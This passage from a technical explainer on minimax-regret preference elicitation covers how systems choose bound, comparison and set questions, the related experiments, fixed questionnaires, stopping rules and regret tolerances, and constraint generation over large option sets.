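| 58.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 5 | 4.20 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4.29 |
| 62.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

All three criteria select a question about B, but they differ on the query point. The worst-case criterion selects 55. Under the average criterion, all the points from 50 to 60 tie, because moving the query point within that range adds as much regret after one answer as it removes after the other. The expected criterion selects 58.75. At that point a yes has a probability of about 61%, so a better result after a yes justifies a worse one after a no.

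The best point is easy to find under each criterion. The average is a straight line between the corners of the two regret functions, so its best value is at a corner. The expected regret multiplies a probability by a regret, both of which change linearly between corners, so it is quadratic there and a simple formula gives its minimum.

Using probabilities to choose questions preserves the main advantage of minimax regret, which is that its guarantee needs no distribution over utility functions. The distribution affects only the choice of question. After the answer, the system removes only the utility functions that the answer contradicts, keeps the rest however improbable they are, and computes minimax regret over them. If the distribution is wrong, the system may ask more questions than necessary, but the stated regret is still an upper limit on the loss, provided the answers are correct.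 A Bayesian recommendation lacks this guarantee because it depends directly on the distribution.

The distribution should still assign some probability to every answer the person might give. Otherwise the system could reject a useful question because it assigns the helpful answer zero probability.

### How the criteria stall

The worst-case criterion can fail at the first question, even though it seems a natural match for a worst-case measure of loss. Suppose there are three options and each could be worth anything from 0 to 100. Minimax regret is 100. The system considers asking whether the first option is worth at least 50. A yes would cut regret to 50, because the first option could then fall short of a rival by at most 50. A no would leave regret at 100, since the second option might still be worth 0 and the third 100, or the other way round. A no would also leave regret at 100 for every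 other query point and for the other two options. Every question therefore scores zero, and a system that stops when no question promises an improvement would stop here, with regret still at 100.

With only two options, an answer of no would limit the first option's value to 50, so the second could fall short of it by at most 50. The third option causes the difficulty because it keeps the adversary's best reply available whatever the person says about the first.

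Pessimism is easier to defend when making a recommendation than when choosing a question, because a recommendation that turns out badly reduces the person's utility, while an unhelpful answer wastes only the effort of answering. Wang and Boutilier therefore argue against avoiding a question just because one answer would be unhelpful, if the other would help.

The average criterion gives the question about 50 a score of 25, so it does not stall in the same way. But it gives a higher score to a worse question. If the query point is $l$, regret is $100 - l$ after a yes and 100 after a no, so the average is lowest at $l = 100$, and the system asks whether the first option is worth at least 100. Unless its value is exactly 100, the person says no. That answer leaves the intervals unchanged, so the system selects the same question again. Wang and Boutilier identify this as a separate kind of stalling,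 in which the best-scoring question is at an endpoint of an interval and only one answer is realistically possible.

The expected criterion avoids the endpoint because a yes there has a probability of zero. For a query point $l$ in this example, the expected regret is

$$\frac{100 - l}{100}\,(100 - l) + \frac{l}{100} \cdot 100$$

which is lowest at $l = 50$, where it is 75. The system asks the sensible question, and has an even chance of halving the regret immediately.

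Wang and Boutilier state that the expected criterion never stalls, meaning that while minimax regret is positive, some question has a positive expected improvement, and at least one answer to the best question reduces regret. This is true when each option has its own value, because a yes to a question about the recommended option raises the lower bound on its value and so reduces its regret against every other option.

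Choosing the question with the largest predicted fall in regret can fail when options are gambles that share outcomes and the recommendation has the same maximum regret against two rivals. Take four outcomes, each worth between 0 and 100, and three gambles, each decided by a coin flip. X yields outcome 1 or 2, Y yields 1 or 3, and Z yields 2 or 4. X is the recommendation, with a maximum regret of 50 against both Y and Z. Its regret against Y depends only on outcomes 2 and 3, and its regret against Z only on outcomes 1 and 4, so an answer about one outcome leaves at least one of these regrets at 50. Switching to Y or Z doesn't help, because each could fall short of the other by 100 and a single answer can remove at most half of that. No bound query can therefore bring minimax regret below 50, and every such query has an expected improvement of zero. A system can break the tie by asking a current-solution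 question instead, since halving the relevant gaps eventually reduces regret.

### Experiments with bids and flights

Wang and Boutilier tested the criteria on an agent that bids for three goods in three simultaneous auctions. For each good it can make a low, medium or high bid, with a known price and a known chance of winning. This gives 27 possible decisions and eight possible outcomes, one for each combination of goods won. The value of one good to the user may depend on which others the agent wins, so each combination needs its own utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers drew 40 random utility functions, used them to simulate the user's answers, and let each strategy ask up to 40 questions.

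The expected criterion was clearly the best of the three. It reduced average minimax regret to below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. True regret fell faster, to under 0.1 within five questions and nearly to zero within 20. The average criterion often stalled and still had a minimax regret of 0.18 after 40 questions. It did worse than choosing questions at random, which performed reasonably well on such a small problem.

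The worst-case criterion stalled within five questions in every trial. At that point, minimax regret averaged 0.8 and true regret averaged 0.3. The simulated users' utilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the system started in much the same position as with three options that could each be worth anything from 0 to 100.

A larger version with four goods had 81 decisions and 16 outcomes. The expected criterion again performed best, but this time the average criterion did better than random questions. With more outcomes to ask about, a random question is less likely to concern one that matters.

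The researchers also tested the expected criterion on flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The system chose among 20 flights, and the 64 outcomes combined arrival delays, missed connections, travel times to the hotel and lost hotel rooms. The expected criterion easily beat random questions when the simulated travellers' utilities were spread evenly over the whole range.

To test how much a wrong distribution would matter, they then drew the travellers' utilities from a narrow bell-shaped distribution, with a variance of 0.03 for each utility. One version of the system roughly approximated that distribution with three uniform distributions over parts of the range, and its true regret reached zero within four questions in every trial. A second version wrongly assumed that all utilities were equally likely, but its minimax regret and true regret also fell very quickly. Random questions did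 very poorly.

This supports the claim that the distribution need not be accurate, but the test was mild because a uniform distribution treats every possible utility function as equally likely. A confident distribution centred on the wrong values would be a harder case, and it might well arise if a system learned about its users from an unrepresentative group. The guarantee would still hold, but the experiment doesn't show how many extra questions the system would need to reach a low regret.

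### Looking only one question ahead

All three criteria are *myopic*, meaning that they judge a question by its immediate effect and ignore the questions that may follow. In the example with three options worth between 0 and 100, no single question can guarantee a regret below 100, but two can guarantee a regret of at most 50. The system first asks whether the first option is worth at least 50. If it is, choosing that option gives a regret of at most 50. If not, the system asks the same about the second option. If the second option is worth at least 50, it falls short of any rival by at most 50. Otherwise, neither of the first two options is worth more than 50, so the third falls short by at most 50. A no to the first question leaves the maximum regret at 100, but the second question can guarantee 50 only because of that answer.

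A system that planned all its questions would choose the first by considering every answer, the best next question after each answer, and so on to the end. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, formulate this as a nested problem. With $K$ questions $q_1, \dots, q_K$ and answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, it is

$$\min_{q_1} \max_{a_1} \; \min_{q_2} \max_{a_2} \cdots \min_{q_K} \max_{a_K} \; MMR(\mathcal{U}_{a_1, \dots, a_K})$$

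where $\mathcal{U}_{a_1, \dots, a_K}$ is the candidate set left after all the answers. The number of cases multiplies with every question. The car-rental problem has 150 parameters, so even with midpoint questions only, looking one question ahead takes 300 minimax calculations, one for each answer to each question. Looking two ahead takes 90,000. At 83 seconds each, roughly the time per question that Boutilier and colleagues report for the current-solution strategy on that problem, the first would take about seven hours and the second almost three months, before the customer had answered anything.

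Vayanos and colleagues therefore choose each question as if it were the last. They use the worst-case criterion, but they ask which of two items the person prefers. In simulations with 50 randomly generated people, they recorded the normalised regret that each method could guarantee for each person, and took the worst result. This averaged 0.38 over data sets and interview lengths for their method, compared with 0.77 for random questions and 0.82 for Toubia and colleagues' polyhedral method. The best of the other methods they tested scored 0.58.

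So the worst-case criterion can work well, despite its failure in the bidding experiment. It probably works in the other studies because their items share attributes, and the unknowns are the weights the person gives to those attributes. An answer about two items therefore gives information about all the others, unlike an answer about one combination of goods in the bidding problem, which gives no information about the rest.

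Vayanos and colleagues also checked whether questions should be chosen by the same measure as the recommendation. Questions chosen to reduce worst-case regret led to an average worst-case regret of 0.53, against 0.58 for questions chosen to raise the lowest possible utility. The second set led to a higher guaranteed utility, 0.84 against 0.75. Each set did better on its own measure, although the difference in regret was small.

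Even looking one question ahead may be unnecessary. On small random problems, the current-solution strategy nearly matched Boutilier and colleagues' *myopically optimal* strategy, which applies the average criterion to midpoint questions only. The average criterion is reasonable here because a midpoint is never at the end of an interval. If all values in the interval are equally likely, each answer has a probability of one half, so the average and expected criteria give the same score.

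Despite its name, the myopically optimal strategy asked only at midpoints, as did the current-solution strategy. The experiment therefore shows only that the current-solution strategy is good at choosing which parameter to ask about. It doesn't show how much a better query point would help, and the choice of query point accounts for most of the gain in the A/B/C example. The myopically optimal strategy also took too long to run on the car-rental and real-estate problems, so we don't know whether the two strategies would perform as similarly there.

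Researchers have also looked for ways to get some of the benefit of prediction with less computation. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) keeps the current-solution strategy's short list of parameters but ranks them by a quick estimate of how much a question about each could reduce minimax regret, instead of by the size of the gap. Each option is best for some region of the possible utility functions, and Wang and Boutilier suggest imitating planning by aiming questions at the corners of these regions. Such questions could rule out several options quickly, even if the first answer did little to reduce regret.

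## Choosing the form of the question: bounds, comparisons and sets

A bound question asks whether an option is worth at least some number, such as 62.5. Few people could answer it unless the system ties its utility scale to outcomes they know. A comparison question instead asks which of two options they prefer, and a set question asks them to pick one from several. These questions differ in how hard they are to answer and in how much an answer can reduce minimax regret.

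### Turning a number into a gamble

Decision analysts tie the scale to known outcomes with a *standard gamble*, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 100. A lottery that gives the best outcome with a 62.5% chance and the worst otherwise has an expected utility of 62.5. The bound query "Is B worth at least 62.5?" then becomes "Would you rather have B for certain, or this lottery?" B's utility is at least 62.5 if the person chooses B, and lower if she chooses the lottery.

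The system can assign any numbers to the two outcomes, as long as the best gets the higher one, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change any choice. But the outcomes must be specific enough for her to imagine, and they must stay the same from one question to the next. They don't have to be available. In the example, none of A, B and C can be worth 100, so the best outcome would be hypothetical.

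In a traditional standard gamble, the person gives the exact probability at which she would be indifferent between the two choices. In the yes-or-no version, she says only whether that probability is above or below a given value, which is easier. The yes-or-no version still assumes that people weigh probabilities as expected utility theory prescribes. If someone treats a 62.5% chance as if it were 50%, her choice of B shows only that she values it at 50 or more, but the system raises B's lower bound too far.

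### Asking which option is better

A comparison query needs neither numbers nor lotteries. If the person prefers $x$ to $y$, the system keeps only the utility functions with $u(x) \ge u(y)$. When utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, with weights $w$, her answer is a linear constraint on the weights:

$$w \cdot (x - y) \ge 0$$

The system can therefore still use linear programs to find pairwise regret. The answer doesn't show how much better $x$ is, so the scale for measuring regret has to come from elsewhere, such as the starting bounds.

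For comparisons, the current-solution strategy asks the person to choose between the recommendation and the rival in the witness. If she prefers the recommendation, no remaining utility function rates the rival higher, so the pairwise regret between them falls to zero. If she prefers the rival, the recommendation's maximum regret does not change, because the utility function in the witness also rates the rival higher and so remains consistent with her answer. Minimax regret then falls only if another option, perhaps the rival, now has a lower maximum regret than the recommendation.

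In the A/B/C example, this strategy's first question is "A or B?", and the questioning stops after either answer. If the person says B, then B is the best of the three, because it is worth at least as much as A, which is worth at least 50, while C is worth at most 48. If she says A, then A is the best. The best bound query, whether B is worth at least 55, left a regret of 5.

One comparison is enough here because A or B is the best option under every candidate. This is unusual when there are many options. If we add D, whose utility lies between 0 and 100, the recommendation becomes A, with D as the rival and a minimax regret of 50. The system asks "A or D?" If she says A, D is worth at most 60, and the system recommends B with a regret of 15. If she says D, D is worth at least 50 and becomes the recommendation, but B could still be worth 80, so regret is 30. Neither answer brings regret within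 a tolerance of 10.

Sometimes neither answer to a comparison reduces regret by itself. If three options could each be worth anything from 0 to 100, comparing the first two leaves regret at 100, because the third could still be worth 100 and the others nothing. Comparing the winner with the third option then reduces regret to zero. Two bound queries could guarantee only that regret falls to 50.

A knockout tournament like this finds the best of $n$ options in $n - 1$ comparisons, whatever their utilities. But if the options have nothing in common, regret can stay at its starting level until the last comparison, leaving the system no reason to stop early. The rental problem has more than 61 billion cars, too many for a tournament. Comparisons work there only because the cars share attributes, so an answer about two of them constrains the utilities of others.

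### Asking about parts of an option

Comparing two cars with 26 attributes each is also hard. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* cites marketing research finding that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier, who wrote the paper, therefore rely mainly on *local queries*, which concern a few attributes at a time. They use a *generalized additive* model, in which utility is a sum of terms for small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap, as in the house-buying problem.

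The overlaps make the individual terms ambiguous. Suppose one term covers a house's yard and fence and another covers its fence and pool. For every house with a fence, adding 10 to the first term and subtracting 10 from the second leaves the total unchanged. The question of how much a large yard with a fence adds to utility therefore has no single answer. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that earlier work on regret-based elicitation had ignored this ambiguity.

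Their solution is to choose a reference house and keep certain attributes at its level. If the reference house has no pool, a local bound query might be: "Assume there is no pool and everything else is equal. Would you rather have a large yard without a fence, or a lottery with a 60% chance of the best combination of yard and fence and a 40% chance of the worst?" The answers place each combination on a local scale $v_1$ from 0 to 1. A similar scale, $v_2$, covers fence and pool with the yard at its reference level. The effect of the fence without a pool is already part of the first group, so the model subtracts it from the second. Apart from a constant, which cancels when the system compares houses, the utility of a house is

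$$\lambda_1 v_1(\text{yard, fence}) + \lambda_2\,[\,v_2(\text{fence, pool}) - v_2(\text{fence, no pool})\,]$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ convert the local scales into a common one. Each weight is the difference in utility between two complete houses, one with the group's best combination and one with its worst, with all other attributes at their reference levels. To find the weights, the system needs *global queries* about complete houses, but only two houses for each group. The car-rental model in the paper has 378 parameters in 13 groups, so 26 complete cars are enough to set the weights.

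To choose among queries, Braziunas and Boutilier estimate how much each could reduce the pairwise regret between the recommendation and its rival. A local bound query at the midpoint of an interval gets the score

$$\lambda\,|C|\,\frac{\text{gap}}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the group's weight in the witness and $C$ is the difference between the value's coefficients in the rival's utility and in the recommendation's. If the value counts equally in both, $C$ is zero and so is the score. This removes a flaw in the original current-solution strategy, which could ask about terms that cancel.

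The score for a comparison of two local values is the estimated fall in regret if the answer rules out the utility function in the witness. The intervals for the two values form a rectangle, which the comparison cuts along the diagonal line where the values are equal. If the answer removes the adversary's current point, the adversary moves to the end of the cut that gives the higher regret.

The A/B/C example shows a limitation of these scores. The adversary's current point puts A at 60 and B at 45. The cut runs from the point where both are worth 50 to the point where both are worth 60, and regret is zero at either end, so "A or B?" scores 15. A midpoint question about B scores higher, at 17.5, which is half of B's gap. Yet the comparison ends the process after either answer, while a no to the midpoint question leaves a regret of 12.5. The score is quick to calculate, but because it measures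 only what the helpful answer would achieve, it can favour a question that guarantees a smaller reduction in regret.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested several mixtures of queries on the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments, averaging results over 20 simulated users for each. On car rental, strategies with local bound queries reduced minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, even without global queries. Local comparisons alone did worse, although they were very effective for about the first ten questions. Only strategies with global bound queries reduced regret to zero. Recalculating the recommendation took about a second.

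A system can therefore leave the hardest questions until last, or skip them if a small regret is acceptable. This result depends on the simulations' starting bounds on the utilities of the complete cars and apartments that set the weights, which gave the system a rough common scale before it asked anything. With much wider starting bounds, local queries would leave more regret.

### Letting the person choose from a set

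A shopping site that displays several products is recommending them, and it also learns about the customer's preferences from the one she picks. These two purposes could conflict, since the products most likely to please her might not be the ones that reveal most about her preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier (2009) used a measure they call *setwise* regret to prove that the two do not conflict under minimax regret.

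The *setwise regret* of a set $S$ is the most that the person could lose by having to choose from $S$, if she picks her favourite:

$$SMR(S; \mathcal{U}) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \max_{x' \in X} \left[\,u(x') - \max_{x \in S} u(x)\,\right]$$

The adversary picks the utility function before the user chooses from the set, so she can respond to it. The best pair to recommend from A, B, C and D is {B, D}. Its setwise regret is 15, which occurs when A is worth 60, B is worth 45 and D is no better than B. The pair {A, B} has a setwise regret of 50, because D could be worth 100 while A is worth 50.

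The value of the same set as a question is the highest minimax regret that could remain after she picks her favourite:

$$WR(S; \mathcal{U}) = \max_{x \in S} MMR(\mathcal{U}_{S,x})$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{S,x}$ contains the candidates under which $x$ is the best option in $S$. Asking "B or D?" leaves a regret of 15 after either answer, while the current-solution question, "A or D?", can leave 30.

The theorem is that the best set of $k$ options to recommend is also a best set of $k$ options to ask about, and that its two values are equal. The proof has three steps:

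1. After the person picks an option from a set, the system could simply recommend that option. The regret left by asking therefore never exceeds the setwise regret, so $WR(S) \le SMR(S)$.
2. Take any set $S'$ and replace each option with the one the system would recommend if the person picked it. Call the result $T(S')$. A person who chooses freely from $T(S')$ does at least as well as she would with the recommendation that follows her answer to $S'$. Hence $SMR(T(S')) \le WR(S')$.
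3. Let $S^*$ be the best set to recommend. Its setwise regret is no higher than that of $T(S')$.

Together, these steps give

$$WR(S^*) \le SMR(S^*) \le SMR(T(S')) \le WR(S')$$

so no other set of the same size is a better question than $S^*$. The equality of the two values follows by taking $S^*$ itself as $S'$. In the example, take {A, D} as $S'$. The system recommends B after the answer A, and D after the answer D, so $T(S')$ is {B, D}, the best pair.

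The second step works for any question with $k$ possible answers, not only for choices among options, so it also covers bound queries. No yes-or-no question can guarantee a lower regret after a single correct answer than the best comparison does. With A, B, C and D, the best bound query is whether D is worth at least 62.5, which can leave a regret of 17.5, compared with 15 for "B or D?"

This is a strong argument for comparisons, but it applies only to choosing one question ahead under the worst-case criterion. It assumes that the system can show any available option and that the person correctly identifies her favourite. It doesn't account for the effort of comparing complete options. It also doesn't work in reverse, because a set can be an excellent question but a poorer recommendation.

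Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with five options that have two attributes each: option 1 (0.35, 0.68), option 2 (0.9, 0.2), option 3 (0, 0.75), option 4 (1, 0) and option 5 (0.5, 0.3). The person's weights on the two attributes are unknown but sum to 1. Option 5 is never the best, but it is the recommendation because it falls short of the best option by at most 0.5, the smallest worst-case shortfall of the five. The table compares the best sets with those from a *chain of adversaries*, a quick method that starts with the recommendation and repeatedly adds the option the adversary would choose against the set so far.

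| Options shown | Best set | Setwise regret | Set from the chain | Setwise regret | Regret after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 4 | 0.07 | 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.047 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

For two options, the chain gives the current-solution comparison, which is a good question because the answer reduces regret from 0.5 to at most 0.1. But if the customer just bought her favourite of the two, she could lose 0.45. With the best pair she could lose at most 0.07, whether she buys immediately or answers and waits for a new recommendation. The best pair leaves out option 5, the best single recommendation, because option 5 is a compromise and adds little once she can choose between two specialised options.

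Finding the best set exactly takes a lot of computation, because a catalogue of $n$ products has roughly $n^k$ sets of $k$ products to check. When the options are configurations instead of a list, Viappiani and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. It finds the best set against a short list of utility functions, then finds the utility function that gives that set the highest regret and adds it to the list. It repeats these steps until no utility function gives a higher regret than those already listed. The search has to include utility functions under which two members of the set tie, because setwise regret can be highest there.

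*Query iteration* is a faster method that repeatedly applies the replacement from the second step of the proof until setwise regret stops falling. A replacement never raises setwise regret, but the process can stop at a set that is not the best. Starting from the current-solution pair guarantees a question at least as good as that pair.

*Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) gives a Bayesian version of the theorem, which uses expected utility instead of regret. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarizes both results and reports computing times for the Bayesian version. With 506 products, finding the best question directly took two weeks, finding it through the equivalent recommendation problem took two days, and query iteration took 0.05 seconds. These figures show how much time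 the equivalence and query iteration can save, although regret calculations take different amounts of time.

### Fixing the questions in advance

All the methods so far use each answer to choose the next question. A paper questionnaire can't do this, and neither can a controlled study that has to give everyone the same questions. Vayanos and colleagues therefore also consider choosing $K$ comparisons before the person answers any of them:

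$$\min_{q_1, \dots, q_K} \; \max_{a_1, \dots, a_K} MMR(\mathcal{U}_{a_1, \dots, a_K})$$

The system still uses the answers to choose its recommendation, but not to choose its questions. This can greatly increase the number of questions it needs. With ten options that could each be worth anything from 0 to 100, a tournament finds the best in nine comparisons. A fixed questionnaire needs all 45 pairs, because any pair it leaves out might be the top two. Shared attributes narrow this gap, because the answers about some pairs then settle others.

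Choosing the fixed questions is also computationally hard. Vayanos and colleagues prove that just calculating how much regret a given list of questions could leave is NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very quickly with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from the number of possible answer patterns, which doubles with each question and reaches 1,024 for ten questions.

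Their algorithm starts with a few of the patterns instead of listing them all. It chooses questions that work well for those, finds the pattern for which the questions do worst, adds it and chooses again. It also considers only one order for each set of questions, since ten questions can be ordered in more than three million ways. In tests with the maximin criterion, the two measures together made the calculation 135 times faster on average. A quicker approximate version came within about 2% of the optimum on average.

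The same tests show how much adaptation might help. The table gives the minimum utility the system could guarantee, scaled so that 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the person's preferences.

| Number of questions | Fixed in advance | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Three adaptive questions did better than ten fixed ones, even though the adaptive method looked only one question ahead. It also found each question in under a second, while the ten fixed questions took more than two hours to find. But the true gap in performance is probably smaller than the table shows. The figures for fixed questions cover every possible pattern of answers, while the adaptive figures are the worst results among 50 simulated people, who may not have included the hardest cases.

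In the results Vayanos and colleagues report, their fixed questions reduced worst-case regret by about a quarter compared with random ones, from an average of 0.66 to 0.51. They write that the reduction was by a factor of two, but that figure matches their adaptive results.

They also prove that if the system can recommend any blend of options, no number of comparisons can raise the utility that it can guarantee in advance. This result favours regret over maximin as a guide to choosing questions. For example, suppose a budget is to be divided between two projects whose values per unit add up to 1. An even split guarantees a utility of 0.5. Learning which project the person values more doesn't improve that guarantee, since she might value them almost equally, so maximin gives no reason to ask. Maximum regret starts at 0.5, because she might care about only one project, but falls to zero once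 she says which one she prefers, since the whole budget should then go there.

### Studies with real users

Simulated users answer a gamble over complete cars as easily as a choice between two colours, so simulations cannot measure how much effort a question takes. According to Vayanos and colleagues, surveys usually stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people. Researchers often ask which of two items someone prefers instead of how strongly they prefer it, because people make fewer errors on the simpler question. Ten questions may be too few for a problem as large as car rental, where Braziunas and Boutilier's simulated users answered up to 40 before regret fell to 0.05.

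*Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) tested regret-based questioning with 40 users. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It represents their preferences with a generalized additive model and uses minimax regret to choose recommendations. The study examined whether participants understood and accepted minimax regret, and how effective the questioning was.

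*Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments* (Pu, Chen and Kumar, 2008) reports two user studies of *example critiquing*, a method that doesn't use regret, in which customers look at sample products and say what they would change. With it, people took less time, made fewer errors and chose more accurately than with a baseline search tool. In the second study, one version also made users more confident in their choices. These results support asking questions through concrete products, but they don't show whether products selected by setwise regret would work better than those selected by simpler rules.

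## Deciding when to stop

The questioning loop ends when minimax regret is within the tolerance. A designer therefore has to choose a tolerance and calculate minimax regret accurately enough to rely on it. Some systems follow other rules, such as stopping after ten questions or when the next question is expected to help little. All the rules in this section assume that the person answers correctly and that her real utility function is in the candidate set.

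### What stopping at the tolerance guarantees

Suppose the system stops with minimax regret at or below a tolerance $\tau$ and recommends $x^*$. Then

$$u(x') - u(x^*) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x' \in X \text{ and every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

No available option beats the recommendation by more than $\tau$ under any remaining candidate. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives the same guarantee for agents that act over many steps. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) has an expected value more than $\tau$ above the recommended policy's, whichever candidate reward function is the real one.

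The guarantee is only relative to the other available options. If every apartment on the market is damp, a regret of zero means the person gets the least bad one. When outcomes are uncertain, the guarantee limits the loss in expected utility, so a patient can still have a bad outcome from the treatment that was best for her.

Every option has its own maximum regret, so the system can also show this limit for an option it does not recommend. At the start of the A/B/C example, the person could lose at most 15 by taking B and at most 30 by taking A. If she likes A for a reason that the model leaves out, she can decide whether that reason is worth the weaker guarantee. She can also stop after any question and see the limit at that point.

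### Five rules applied to one interview

In the current-solution interview from the earlier comparison, four questions reduced minimax regret from 15 to 1.875. The answer to a fifth question, whether A is worth at least 57.5, is no, which brings regret to zero. The table shows where different stopping rules would end this interview.

| Rule | Questions asked | Minimax regret at the end |
|---|---|---|
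| Stop when regret is at most 5 | 4 | 1.875 |
| Stop when regret is zero | 5 | 0 |
| Stop when the next question's worst-case improvement is below 1 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Stop when the next question's average improvement is below its cost, set at 3 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Stop after three questions | 3 | 6.25 |

Only the first two rules look at the guarantee itself. Their drawback is that nobody knows beforehand how long the interview will take.

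A system that waits for zero regret may never stop. If A and B were both worth exactly 57, bound queries would keep narrowing their intervals around 57 without ever proving that one was at least as good as the other. If the two values differed by 0.1, the system would have to locate both to within about 0.1, using most of its questions on a choice that hardly matters. A single comparison query settles either case, and a small positive tolerance for regret makes even that query unnecessary.

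To keep their algorithms simple, Wang and Boutilier use the predicted-improvement rule, which stops the process when the best available question has a predicted improvement below a threshold. In the table, this rule stops after two questions because a yes to the third would leave regret at 6.25. But predicted improvement only measures the effect of the next question, so the possible loss may still be large when the process stops. In the bidding experiment, for example, the worst-case criterion stalled with minimax regret at 0.8 out of a possible 1.

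A stopping rule based on average improvement can also end the questioning too early. In the car-rental simulations, the first 80 questions reduced regret by about 0.2 percentage points each. A system that required a predicted improvement of one point from every question might have stopped with most of the initial 18% regret remaining. Low predicted improvement is a better reason to try another kind of question, such as a comparison, than to stop.

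Boutilier and colleagues mention the cost rule as an alternative to a fixed tolerance. It requires the designer to express the effort of answering in the same units as utility. More questions can gain the person at most her current loss, which cannot exceed minimax regret. When minimax regret is below the effort of answering one question, no further question is worth asking, so there is no point in setting a tolerance lower than that effort.

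Above that level, the cost rule is harder to justify, because a fall in minimax regret is not the same as a gain in utility. At the start of the example, asking whether B is worth at least 55 reduces the guaranteed limit on her loss from 15 to 5. But if all values within the intervals are equally likely, the average loss from taking B immediately is only about 1.5, so even complete knowledge of her preferences would gain her only that much on average. If the question costs 2, it is worth asking when the benefit is measured by the fall in regret, but not when it is measured by the average gain. Measuring the benefit by regret makes sense for someone who values the guarantee itself, as the procurement clients did.

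A fixed question budget makes the length of the interview predictable, which matters when people tire after about ten questions. It doesn't guarantee a level of regret in advance, but the system can calculate the regret at the end. The budget also works well with a regret tolerance, where the system stops at whichever limit it reaches first. If the budget runs out first, the system tells the person how much she could still lose and lets her decide whether to continue.

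### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance of 10 means nothing without a utility scale. Multiplying every utility by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ leaves all the person's preferences unchanged, but regret becomes

$$[a\,u(x') + b] - [a\,u(x) + b] = a\,[u(x') - u(x)]$$

Regret is a difference between utilities, so adding a constant to every utility leaves it unchanged, but multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies regret by the same number. If the A/B/C utilities ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, minimax regret would start at 0.15 instead of 15. A tolerance of 10 would then end every interview before the first question, and the designer would have to change it to 0.1 to keep the same rule.

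An absolute tolerance is easier to choose when the scale has clear endpoints. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 100, a loss of 10 is equivalent to a 10-percentage-point drop in the chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. Utilities can also be the amounts of money the person would pay for each feature, a case Boutilier and colleagues mention. The tolerance is then a sum of money, which the designer can compare directly with the cost of the person's time.

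The alternative is a relative tolerance, which can be defined in several ways. Boutilier and colleagues report regret as a share of the best option's utility. Their simulations start with a minimax regret of 399 for car rental and 764 for real estate, which are easier to interpret as 18% and 40%. But the percentage depends on where zero is on the utility scale. Suppose regret is 15 and the best option is worth 60, so the share is 25%. Adding 100 to every utility changes no preference and leaves regret at 15, but the share falls to 15/160, or about 9%, so a tolerance of 10% would now stop the questioning. Dividing regret by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes avoids this problem.

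A system could instead divide the current regret by the initial regret. One method tested in *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) ends its first series of questions when regret has fallen to 10% of its initial value. This measure does not depend on the scale, but it gives a looser guarantee to people about whom the system knew less at the start. 10% of the initial regret is 1.5 with A, B and C, and 5 when D is also available.

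Benabbou and colleagues also measured how the tolerance affects the length of an interview. Their algorithm, RIGA, keeps a small population of sets of possible preference weights, each paired with the best solution it can find for those weights. It asks the person to compare solutions until minimax regret within the population is at or below the tolerance, then mixes and alters the weights to make a new population. One test involved choosing 50 of 100 items, each scored on five objectives. The simulated person's utility was a weighted sum of the five totals. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

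| Tolerance | Questions | Actual loss, as a percentage of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 13.9 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 0.57 |

These tolerances are apparently also fractions of the initial regret. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.3 saved 29 questions and added 0.12 percentage points to the loss. Raising it further to 0.7 saved fewer than two more questions and added three times as much loss. Most of the saving therefore came from no longer requiring zero regret. Benabbou and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise, but 0.3 looks better on these figures because it halves the loss and adds less than one question.

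### Calculating minimax regret with billions of options

With three options, a system can compare every pair. With 62 billion possible rental cars, it cannot even list them. Boutilier and colleagues start by rewriting the problem so that the system looks for an option $x$ and the smallest number $M$ that satisfies

$$M \ge R(x, x'; \mathcal{U}) \quad \text{for every } x' \in X$$

There is one constraint for each rival $x'$, but most rivals are never the worst threat to any sensible choice. *Constraint generation*, a standard technique in operations research, adds rivals only when they turn out to matter:

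1. Start with a list that contains one arbitrary rival.
2. Find the option with the lowest maximum regret against the rivals on the list.
3. Search all the available options for the rival that gives this option its highest regret.
4. If that regret is higher than the figure from the second step, add the rival to the list and return to the second step. If the two figures are equal, the option is the recommendation and the figure is minimax regret.

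The table shows these steps for A, B, C and D, with D between 0 and 100 as before and B as the first rival on the list.

| Round | Rivals on the list | Best option against the list | Its regret against the list | Its regret against all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | B, D | A | 50 | 50 |

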